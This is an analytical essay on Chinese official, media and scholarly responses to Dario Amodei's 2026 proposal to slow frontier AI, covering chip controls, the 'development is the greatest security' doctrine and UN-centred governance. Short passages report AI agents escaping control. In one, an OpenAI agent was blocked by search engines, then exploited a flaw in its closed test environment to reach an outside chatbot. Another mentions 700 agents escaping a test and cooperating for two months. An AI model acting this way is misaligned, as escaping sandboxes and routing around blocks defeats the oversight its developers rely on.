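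On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless in fact and in law, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly of the industry. Stan presents a line from the ministry's statement, about American "technological hegemony in AI", as a reply to Amodei's essay, but Global Times, Stan's source for the quotation, dates the statement to a few days before the essay appeared.

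Guancha.cn's article of 14 September could cause a similar confusion because it closes its account of the American debate with a remark by another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, who opposed "distorting facts" and smearing China. She said this on 11 September, a day before Amodei published. The dates matter because replies from two ministries would suggest a coordinated government campaign against the slowdown proposal, but the only reply on record is one spokesman's answer to a reporter's question.

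### What *Global Times* argued

*Global Times* was quicker and much harsher. On 13 September it published *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), whose title accuses America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI. The Beijing city newspaper reposted it the same day. Foreign reports mostly repeated the label, but the article's reasoning is more interesting.

*Global Times* concedes that rapid progress in AI has brought all of humanity security risks, ethical problems and a danger of loss of control. It objects to the order of Amodei's plan. He would first "choke" China by cutting off chips and blocking distillation, then negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions, only after the gap had widened. The newspaper concludes that he has turned a technical problem into a political one. It compares his plan with Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains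 that excludes China.

The piece's last argument is that China can't be left out of a slowdown because it is one of the world's largest and most open suppliers of AI. It says that splitting the industry in two would make mistakes more damaging and loss of control more likely, which would defeat the purpose of slowing down. I think this is the piece's best argument if the usual Chinese estimate is right that the country's models are three to six months behind, because a slowdown without China would then postpone the danger by only a few months. But this is a reason for China to join talks on slowing down, which is not the impression the headline gives.

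*Global Times* ran a longer English report the next day, which People's Daily Online reprinted. It cites three named experts. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by admitting that a worldwide slowdown needs China while asking for measures to hold China back. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since states often try to gain an advantage before they negotiate. But trying to hold China back gives it a good reason to delay negotiating until it has caught up.

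Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robotics and AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, argues that technology companies gain in the short term from making AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", with more political influence, higher barriers against competitors and a higher valuation. Liu still thinks the long-term risks deserve serious attention.

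The third expert, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, has argued for talks more persistently than almost anyone. She told the newspaper that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models, and that Amodei wants further restrictions partly to protect his company's advantage. Her colleague Sun has said that calls for regulation have become hard to distinguish from calls for advantage. Both scholars are leading advocates of cooperation, but they accept part of the argument that American safety talk serves containment.

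Xiao's commercial explanation is plausible but incomplete. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that Amodei warned that AI might seize power and supported chip controls on China in the same January 2026 essay. He published it six months before the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model that most alarmed American investors. Anthropic already had Chinese competitors in January, so the timing doesn't rule out a commercial motive, but it suggests that he also has other reasons for his view.

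On 16 September *Global Times* extended the charge from one man to the whole American debate. Qi Xijia (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported that Americans who wanted to slow AI development and those who refused were both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told her that no company would slow down, and that each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

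### Hu Xijin's cage

The nationalist Hu Xijin wrote about the subject three times in six days, and his posts treat AI as a real danger and American safety talk as part of an effort to contain China. *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (Hu, 2026) begins with people in Chinese technology circles who had followed Amodei's reasoning and thought he was protecting humanity. Hu says he respects them and believes that Amodei does want to reduce the risk, but he argues that Amodei also wants the slowdown to be a cage for Chinese AI and has said so openly.

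Hu's explanation is unusual. He says American laboratories have built an enormous brain by piling up chips, while the body it needs, meaning electricity, factories and practical uses, has lagged behind. China has fewer chips but puts its models to work in banks, factories, power grids and hospitals. He concludes that American companies need to slow both their own agents, which they can no longer control, and China's "AI+", the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the whole economy. They cannot slow AI+ themselves, so they turn to Washington.

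The comparison flatters China, and it doesn't explain why an agent built on Chinese models would be any easier to control. Hu himself says that almost everyone he knows who uses OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, keeps it on a separate computer for fear it might steal their passwords. He dismisses as nonsense the idea that China's open models carry a greater risk of loss of control because anyone can alter them. Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University and another critic of Washington, disagrees. He accuses the Americans of doing what they accuse others of, but in *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (2026) he also says that China should face the security risks of open-source models and limit them through rules and cooperation.

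### The measures they cite

Chinese writers usually start with the first Trump administration's decision to put Huawei on the Entity List. They then turn to the chip controls of October 2022 and the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy of guarding a few technologies very strictly. By August 2026, Guancha.cn was telling readers that the second Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models outright.

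In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to the Entity List, and in March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, citing military uses in both cases. Zhipu had signed the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the academy had helped host the Beijing meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on their red lines. The department did not list them for their safety work, and an institute can do such work and also serve the armed forces. But a Chinese scientist could reasonably conclude that joining safety exchanges earns no goodwill in Washington. According to Hu's post of 21 July, the department considered listing several more Chinese AI laboratories that year.

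American companies have added their own restrictions. In his July post, Hu complains that Anthropic called China a hostile country in 2025 and barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services. He also complains that its programming tool, Claude Code, turned out to contain hidden code for monitoring Chinese users, and he quotes Amodei as comparing selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Hu Dingkun contrasts these bans with the openness of Chinese models, which people in any country can use.

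Accusations of copying intensified during 2026. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) lists a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and an arrangement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to counter distillation. The Fudan scholars call distillation a widely accepted technique that Americans have relabelled as theft and a threat to national security. The September advisory went further by naming Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu and stating that the Chinese government probably knew.

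In his post of 9 September, Hu replies that Europe and Japan can buy the best chips and use every American model, yet have built nothing to rival China's. This shows that copying alone cannot produce a strong model, but it leaves open whether Chinese companies copied.

The same post also cites Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, who had said that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets for espionage. It adds that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had suggested that the United States consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China seemed likely to reach artificial general intelligence first. Hu acknowledges that a think tank does not make policy. But the proposal bears on the argument more directly than any chip rule, because it justifies bombing China on the basis of a belief about how powerful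 AI will become. It would be hard for a Chinese reader who knew of the proposal to treat American warnings about superintelligence as neutral science.

The American record is more mixed than these lists suggest. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the Trump administration upset Washington's own security experts in 2025 by allowing Nvidia to resume selling H20 chips to China. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models affected America's allies as well as China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly supported the use of Chinese models, and nearly 200 founders of American start-ups asked Trump in July not to cut off their access to these models. Most of these examples come from the Chinese articles themselves, which present them as exceptions.

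### Who draws which conclusion

The ministries reject the American framing but accept talks. They dispute particular accusations, defend Chinese companies and complain about hegemony, but they do not object to the dialogue itself.

Party media are angrier but usually still call for cooperation. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), published in June, accuses American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing Chinese AI and deliberately building barriers to cooperation. It says the smears are a problem because the two presidents have just agreed on a dialogue and cooperation is in both countries' interests. Hu Dingkun likewise ends his attack on the American "supervillain" by calling on the two countries to govern AI together and control its risks. Even Hu Xijin, who tells readers not to expect the Americans to keep to the rules, says that China and the United States need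 to communicate. Meanwhile, he wants China to prepare for the worst and retaliate for every sanction.

Scholars express a similar mix of views in calmer language. *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China*, published in May 2025 by CICIR's technology and cybersecurity institute, describes an American effort to spread its own AI abroad while reducing China's influence over AI worldwide. CICIR's specialists on the United States made their case for joint leadership a year later. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), in *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, write that Trump has removed ethics from American AI policy and made sanctions systematic. They still see considerable room for cooperation on safety, international standards and stopping the spread of AI weapons. They propose treating each field differently, by managing competition in basic research, studying risks together and concentrating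 on avoiding crises in military matters.

A smaller group doubts the danger itself. Ma and Li come close to this view when they treat warnings of runaway AI as a sales pitch, although they question the speakers' sincerity more than the science. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes more confident doubters, who see AI doomsday as remote and Western and think the state could simply pull the plug, shut down the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. In their view, talks about loss of control offer China nothing, so any concession would be a pure loss and "trap" is the natural word for the talks. Most writers who make the containment charge make a weaker claim, that talks are worth having but Washington will try to use them.

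### Whom a slowdown would favour

The claim that a slowdown would preserve the American lead is the easiest part of the argument to test, because it only takes simple arithmetic. In an invented example, Chinese laboratories are six months behind, and each side makes twelve months of progress a year at full speed. American laboratories then work at half speed for one year. Real progress is less regular than this.

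| What happens during the year | American progress | Chinese progress | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| China continues at full speed | 6 months | 12 months | None |
| China also works at half speed | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Chip controls hold China to a third of full speed | 6 months | 4 months | 8 months |

An American slowdown alone would let China catch up, so it could not contain China. Amodei worries about this outcome, and his condition that democracies keep their lead is meant to prevent it. The case against him depends entirely on the chip controls. With strong enough controls, American companies could slow down for a year and still extend their lead, which is the cage that Hu describes.

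If Chinese laboratories worked at half speed, their gap with American laboratories would be the same whether Beijing had agreed to the slowdown or the laboratories lacked chips. By agreeing, Beijing could ask for something in return, whereas with a chip shortage Washington would have made the choice for it. But even a perfectly equal agreement would leave China six months behind, a real disadvantage for the country in second place. Beijing would accept such an agreement only if it thought the danger from AI was worse than staying behind, or if it received some compensation.

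Amodei could answer that the controls give American companies time to be careful. If they used all of that time for safety, frontier development would be more cautious and China would be no further behind than before. But the plan as the Chinese press describes it would not oblige them to do this, and Amodei told American readers that the lead would grow. Whatever he intends, a proposal that restricts China now and promises to restrict the United States later favours the United States.

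### Motives and risks

A risk can be real even if the people warning about it have a suspicious motive. If 700 agents did escape from a test and cooperate for nearly two months, that happened whether or not Anthropic benefits from people knowing about it. Hu and *Global Times* both accept this, which makes their position much stronger than Li's. The argument from motive also applies to Chinese companies that give away powerful models, since they would benefit if nobody worried about such models.

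The link between the people who warn about AI and the government that imposes restrictions is weaker than the argument needs. The Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei proposed it, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and then called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also opposed any moratorium. Hu Dingkun's own article cites Bessent as saying that the greatest risk in AI is a Chinese lead, rather than safety or unemployment. Officials who talk like this are fairly open about wanting to stay ahead of China, so they have little need to disguise that aim as concern for AI safety.

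Qi Xijia's report answers that both American camps want the same thing. But that answer would fit any evidence, since an American proposal to slow down and a refusal to do so would both count as containing China. It therefore doesn't help Chinese negotiators decide which American proposals to accept.

Amodei is also atypical of those who fear AI. Hassabis, who supported the call to slow down, rarely speaks publicly about China, according to Guancha.cn's article. Hu concedes that Altman has not publicly attacked China's open models as Amodei has. The Western scientists who drafted red lines with Yao and Zhang asked for limits on everyone's systems, so an agreement on those red lines would restrict American companies as much as Chinese ones.

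A more useful test is to ask what each side would give up under each proposal. Stopping chip sales before any talks clearly fails this test. A joint speed limit is harder to judge, for the reasons in the table. Much of what Xiao and Sun want to discuss passes easily, because telling the other government about an escaped agent or keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions would not change China's access to chips or its position in the race.

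## The doctrine that development is the greatest security

Many Chinese officials would probably refuse to slow AI development even if they fully trusted American motives, because falling behind worries them more. The idea that development is the greatest security is older than today's AI systems, and Xi first applied it to the poverty of much of Asia.

### From Asian poverty to AI

On 21 May 2014 Xi spoke in Shanghai at a summit of the Conference on Interaction and Confidence-Building Measures in Asia, a regional security forum. "For most Asian countries, development means the greatest security," he said, according to the Foreign Ministry's English text, *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation* (Xi, 2014). The Chinese version, which *People's Daily* printed the next day, reads 对亚洲大多数国家来说，发展就是最大安全. Xi did not mention AI in the speech. He was explaining how peace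 could last, and he recommended better livelihoods and a smaller gap between rich and poor.

Quoted alone, the slogan omits Xi's qualifications. He limited it to most Asian countries, and two sentences earlier he called security "the precondition for development". He also called for giving development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). The speech still matters because the Party reprinted it, as *New Approach for Asian Security Cooperation*, in *The Governance of China*, the official collection of Xi's speeches. In October 2023 the government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (全球人工智能治理倡议) applied the equal-weight phrase to AI.

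Officials now more often speak of "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Chen Yixin (2026), the minister of state security, explained the formula in *Qiushi* in April. The Party's Central Committee has made it one of the principles of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Chen writes that neither development nor security can last without the other. He credits Xi with saying that security, like development, is a "hard truth" (硬道理), a phrase Deng Xiaoping had used for development alone.

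Chen also calls development the Party's "primary task" and national security its "number one priority", so an official can't tell from these phrases which comes first when the two conflict.

A sharper version for AI is 不发展才是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity". It comes from the headline of an interview that the scientist and educator Gong Ke gave to Caixin in October 2026, two weeks after about 400 scientists called for an international body to coordinate safeguards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The slogan is therefore Gong's, or perhaps a headline writer's, and should not be treated as a Party formula. In the headline, it follows a statement that AI development must be united with safety. Gong thinks it wrong to stand still in pursuit of absolute safety, but he wants engineers to build ethical rules into their designs and monitor models for as long as they are in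 use. In his preface to *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI* (Gong, Ji and colleagues, 2024), he had already presented governance as a way to "better and faster" development.

### Why weakness seems so dangerous

The reasoning starts from a fear of coercion. In *Qiushi*, Chen describes a world in which some countries revive armed invasion and put others under "extreme pressure". He says that technological competition between the great powers has reached the stage of "close-quarters combat". His main example for AI is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where AI helped to combine intelligence, identify targets and support commanders' decisions. A country without such systems might have to give in to one that has them. An essay published by CISS adds the historical argument that great powers must always stay in the first rank of technology. It also says that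 AI differs from earlier technologies because safety and governance will help decide who wins.

Development also matters to the Party at home. Chen pairs rapid growth with long-term social stability as the Party's "two great miracles". Growth brings jobs and higher incomes, which help keep the Party in power, and officials expect much of that growth to come from AI. Meng Yaxu, in *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展* (2026), reports that AI-related industries should exceed 10 trillion yuan by the end of the current plan. But AI may also destroy jobs, which complicates this argument, and Meng lists changes in employment among AI's risks.

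The last argument is that a country must be able to build a technology to secure it or write its rules. In *大语言模型对国家安全的挑战与应对* (2024), Mo Hongwei of Harbin Engineering University examines how language models threaten data, culture and social stability, and recommends that China develop and control its own. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company 360 and sells AI models for security, wants to "use models to govern models", according to Huanqiu's *2025上合组织论坛* (2025).

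*A Reshaped World?*, written by Huaqiao University scholars after ChatGPT appeared, argues that leadership in AI brings the power to set standards. Xi had made a similar point to the Politburo in 2018, according to China Media Project, when he spoke of a "lead goose effect", in which the bird at the front sets the direction for the rest.

This part of the argument is sound for cyber defence, because a bank needs good AI tools of its own if attackers have models that find software flaws automatically. It is much less convincing for loss of control, since some of the best-known escapes have happened at the American companies that lead the field.

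Hu Dingkun describes one of them in *Science and Technology Daily*. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was assigned to find out who wrote a blog post. Its search tool found nothing, and Google and Bing blocked it when it tried them. It then found a flaw in its closed test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the highest alarm within 12 minutes, and staff stepped in three minutes later and ended the training task after two and a half hours. OpenAI's technical strength helped the company notice the escape but did not prevent it.

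### Two readings of one formula

Chinese writers interpret the formula about coordinating development and security in two ways. The strong reading is that safety must never slow development, while the weak reading is that development cannot last without safety.

Suppose a Chinese company finds, a week before releasing a new model, that the model will help users attack a power grid. Two officials could both cite Chen and still disagree about what the company should do. One who holds the strong reading would want it to release the model on time and fix the problem later. One who holds the weak reading would make it wait, because a blackout could harm the industry more than a few months' delay would.

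Published official texts mostly support the weak reading. After Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) said that making AI trustworthy does not shackle it, but helps it develop better. Xi had compared AI to a "thousand-li horse", a legendary horse of great speed and endurance, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) explains that China needs the speed for its development, but that a horse without reins may run wild.

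The weak reading has also entered the law. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026), by Zou Xuegeng of the China University of Political Science and Law, discusses the changes. Since January 2026, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has promised state support for algorithms, training data and computing power, and the same sentence calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. In September the Supreme People's Court told judges to give development and security equal weight in AI disputes. Zou argues that stricter rules do not automatically make people safer and looser rules do not automatically endanger them, so the state must keep adjusting the rules.

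Scholars who worry about much worse outcomes use the same language. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan University discuss human extinction in *人工智能生存性风险* (2024), and their remedies include coordinating AI development and security. Yao wrote for English readers a year later, in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025), that China should seize the opportunities of rapid progress but guard against unchecked development.

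Hardly anyone in these texts states the strong reading as a principle, but it shows in what officials emphasise. Chen Gang, the Party secretary of Guangxi, told a meeting of Chinese and Southeast Asian AI ministers in September 2026 that countries should not give up developing AI because of its risks, and should learn to use both the accelerator and the brake. Meng reports that the meeting adopted the first of these statements as one of its five points of agreement. Even at a regulator, the CAC, chief engineer Wu Dong said in November 2025 that China would continue to prioritise AI development under the new five-year plan, as Li Jing (2025) reports in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*.

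### AI+ and the ministries

China's AI+ programme turns the doctrine into numerical targets. The State Council wants adoption of a new generation of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls AI+ China's biggest AI policy in recent years. He says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Xi sees AI as a way to help a huge number of industries, whereas Americans tend to judge every development by whether it brings human-level AI closer.

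The targets measure how widely people use AI, not how powerful the best models are. Factories and hospitals could meet them with existing models. Halting the training of the largest models would therefore not necessarily stop AI+, although the programme would lose later improvements. The stronger objection to a halt is the fear of coercion.

Lee divides the Chinese bodies into those that push adoption, namely the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planner) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and those that push control, namely the CAC and the MSS. Local officials add to the pressure for speed because they want to show results. Guangxi, for example, plans to bring in technology from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, adapt it locally and take it to Southeast Asian markets. This plan may help explain why Chen Gang favours moving fast.

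The division is real, but the agencies' work overlaps. Lee notes that the industry ministry helped issue the rules for labelling AI-generated content and that the CAC supervises the standards body behind China's AI safety framework. DigiChina's *Forum* discusses an initiative that the CAC and the planning commission jointly released in July 2026. The same month, Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a test for problems such as data leaks and false outputs, apparently with the industry ministry involved. All these bodies answer to the same Party leadership, so a disagreement between them is more likely to affect the details of a policy than its direction.

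### Does China argue about safety at all?

Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technological competition. Lee argues that the American debate is about safety versus speed, meaning how fast AI should advance compared with our ability to test and secure it, while the main Chinese debate is about control versus speed. The Party wants AI to spread quickly but also wants to keep its command over information, data and social order.

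Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin published in a CAC magazine on 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported the two together. But the essay was probably not a reply to Amodei, since Caixin describes it as part of carrying out the five-year plan's national security reforms.

Chen names six risks, which *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives in this order:

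1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and undermine the system.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier.
3. Foreign spies collect more secrets, and careless users leak them.
4. Certain countries, plainly meaning the United States, use entity lists and technology controls to hold others back.
5. AI unsettles social governance, for example by making it unclear who is responsible for an automated decision.
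6. AI changes warfare.

Chen puts political security first and has no separate heading for loss of control. According to Lee, Chen warns that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest, and he recommends stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology. He does not propose slowing AI development. The CAC's AI standards also put politics first.

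The second item on Chen's list fits less well. He cites Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI can find software flaws in bulk and carry out complex attacks. He is judging what a frontier model can do and what harm could follow, much as an American safety researcher would. The danger he sees is to China's critical infrastructure, which censorship would not protect.

The Chinese press also openly discusses whether to slow down for safety, a question that Lee calls American. Hu Dingkun's October article is headlined with the question of whether AI needs to slow down. He reports the American arguments for and against, and ends with a general remark that ignoring safety and paying it too much attention both seem unwise. A Caixin editorial in September argued, according to its title, that strictly holding a safety baseline was better than calling for a slowdown. Neither article calls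 for a slowdown.

More recently, in July, Xi spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control", in MIRI's translation. In November, after Lee's essay, *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down either.

Lee admits that frontier risks have a place in Chinese policy and that the two groups of ministries overlap. With those qualifications, Lee's claim is right about which officials have the most power, and it explains China's domestic rules well. It is less useful for predicting what China will discuss with Washington, because a foreign cyberattack or an escaped AI agent threatens both the Party's control and everyone's safety. The claim also makes the American debate look too orderly. Hu quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as calling the choice between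 safety and speed a false one, which is very close to what Xinhua's reporters say about the horse.

### What China could discuss with Washington

Under this doctrine, Chinese officials can judge an American proposal by how much it would slow China's development. The table applies this test to five possible agenda items. The answers are inferences from the doctrine, not stated Chinese positions.

| Agenda item | Cost to Chinese AI development | Strong reading | Weak reading |
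|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Low, unless it restricts open models | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Notice of AI incidents | Low, with some loss of secrecy | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Human control of nuclear launch | None to commercial AI | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A pause in training the largest models | High | Unacceptable | Possible if the danger is grave and everyone stops |
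| A cap on computing power | High at first sight | Unacceptable | Possible on equal terms |

Misuse is already a topic of unofficial talks. CISS discussed it in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. CISS's March 2026 report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, examines how to prevent such misuse without holding back innovation. Its chapters cover terrorists, domestic safeguards and possible joint action by China and the United States. Preventing misuse fits the doctrine because most of the burden would fall on criminals.

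Some safety talks might even help Chinese companies catch up. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can use American work on hard safety and security problems. If he is right, Chinese negotiators have a development-first reason to want exchanges on testing and safety methods, and American negotiators might be less keen on them for the same reason.

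Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". His remarks don't rule out a pause that China helped to design. Lim (2026) likewise writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. But Lee notes that neither government agreed to any slowdown at the September summit, so a jointly designed pause is not imminent.

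A cap on the computing power used to train a model would resemble the limits that arms treaties place on warheads. Some Chinese scholars distrust such comparisons. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn against copying nuclear controls for AI. They say the comparison ignores real differences between the technologies, and that treating China and the United States like the two sides of the Cold War leaves out everyone else.

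Yet a cap on computing power might suit China. If American laboratories trained their largest models with 100 units of computing power and Chinese ones with 30, a common cap of 50 would halve the American figure and leave China room to grow. A cap of 20 would hold both back but remove China's disadvantage in computing power. The Americans might keep their lead in methods, and inspectors would need access to data centres, which Chinese officials may refuse. But if the real fear is of falling behind, an equal cap deserves more consideration than it would get under the strong reading.

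### The reply that accidents cost time too

Several Chinese writers answer the strong reading by arguing that neglecting safety would itself hold China back. Chen's remark that development without security cannot be sustained is the most authoritative version of this argument, though he gives no example of an AI accident that stopped development. Zhou Hongyi calls security problems a bottleneck for the AI industry and warns that an agent that malfunctions or is taken over by an attacker could halt a production line. An English-language essay from CISS accepts that no major power wants to fall behind, but argues that AI may cause systemic risks that spread across borders, and so belongs in high-level talks between China and the United States.

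The best evidence for this reply probably comes from American companies. Hu Dingkun reports that OpenAI paused model training twice within three months after its agents got out of control, and that Anthropic suspended some of its own training for several weeks after similar incidents. These accidents delayed both companies even though no treaty or regulator required them to stop. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips would be even less able to absorb such interruptions.

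A defender of the strong reading could answer that staying at the frontier is worth losing a few weeks, and that a long pause would lose much more time. That has been true so far, but the case against the strong reading is stronger if the next accident could be far worse. Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who fears extinction, argued in a February 2026 interview that safety should come first in any work on superintelligence. China Daily published the interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the words "Better slow than sorry". Development might never resume after the kind of accident he fears. How much weight officials give to this risk depends on how likely they think it is. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority, because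 it considers the danger unlikely in the near term.

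## The case for the United Nations and the Global South

Most countries will never train a frontier model, but all of them will be affected by such models. Many Chinese diplomats and scholars therefore want AI rules to come from forums that any state can join, above all the United Nations. They argue especially on behalf of the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. China counts itself among these countries, so arguments on their behalf usually serve Chinese interests too.

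### Why everyone should have a say

Yao Xu, the secretary general of Fudan University's AI governance centre, and 12 colleagues made the argument at length in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, written for the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and also published by the centre in English as *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*. They see a crisis of legitimacy in which a few make the rules and the many bear them (少数人制定、多数人承受). Their examples include the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and the Hiroshima process of the G7, a group of rich democracies. They say poorer governments lack specialist negotiators and struggle to pay for a place in so many overlapping processes.

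They also think such rules work badly outside the countries that wrote them. Of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, only about 1,500 have enough digital text to train a model, and the leading models are trained mostly on English. Hospitals and courts elsewhere find that the models get local conditions wrong. If a company tests in English whether its model will help a fraudster, then sells the model in a country where fraudsters write in Amharic, the tests would reveal little about the risk there. That country's regulators would also have had no part in designing them.

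Poor countries may also suffer most when AI goes wrong, because they have fewer people who can spot a deepfake campaign or stop an automated cyberattack. Yao and colleagues want an arrangement that gives these countries warnings of new threats, shared tools and help with testing AI systems. Yao had warned in Beijing Review a year earlier of a vacuum "in which the fastest innovators dictate the rules by default".

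The argument that a few powers should not decide for everyone is persuasive for fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs, which will reach every country. But it also applies to China, which is one of those powers. By the Fudan scholars' own figures, American institutions produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3.

### Access as a right

Some Chinese-backed texts describe access to AI as a right. According to Yao and colleagues, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional group that includes China, Russia, India and most of Central Asia, declared at its 2025 Tianjin summit that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. A text from the group's leaders in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* also calls for respect for national sovereignty and a balance between development and security.

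This demand stems from unequal access to computing power and the internet. In November 2025, North America, Europe and Asia had 484 of the world's 500 leading supercomputers. In 2023, 93% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 27% in low-income ones.

The Fudan scholars add price as a less obvious barrier. Companies usually charge for large models by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. An English word is often a single token, but a model may split its equivalent in Thai, Swahili or Amharic into several, or even more than ten. A firm in Bangkok can therefore pay several times as much to ask a question in Thai as a firm in London pays to ask it in English.

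A right to AI could mean that richer countries must help poorer ones, for instance with training or computing power, or that no country may block another's access. A hospital in Uganda mostly needs help, whereas China mostly needs the United States to stop blocking chip sales. An equal right to develop AI would turn China's complaint about chip controls from a trade dispute into a matter of principle that many poorer countries share.

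Neither version can cover every model. The same Fudan report says Anthropic's Claude Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in its first month of closed testing, and warns that releasing such technology publicly could quickly paralyse critical infrastructure. Yet it also recommends open models as China's main contribution to developing countries.

The Fudan scholars partly deal with this by sorting risks. They want international red lines for loss of control over highly autonomous systems, misjudgments by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on power grids, financial networks and space systems. They would let each country decide its own approach to jobs and privacy. An open model with Mythos's abilities would be hard to classify this way, because a Ugandan developer and a criminal could download the same file.

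### From an initiative to an organisation

China has spent three years building institutions based on this case. In October 2023, Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which gave development and security equal weight and backed creating an international AI governance body within the United Nations.

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. Yao and colleagues count 143 countries that co-sponsored or endorsed it, and Yao notes that the United States was one of them. The resolution called for helping developing countries and giving them a stronger voice in AI governance. A rival could support that much more easily than a limit on its own companies.

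The UN has since appointed a 40-member scientific panel to assess AI independently, and it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The Fudan scholars list its themes as open innovation, inclusive development and safety, and say that it moved AI governance from principles towards projects. Alex Colville of the China Media Project was more wary of China's promise to guide AI safety worldwide, given that the state puts its own political security first. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same conference.

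Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of that organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) counts China among the 29. The others include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia.

According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. This brought the total to 37, about a fifth of the UN's 193 members.

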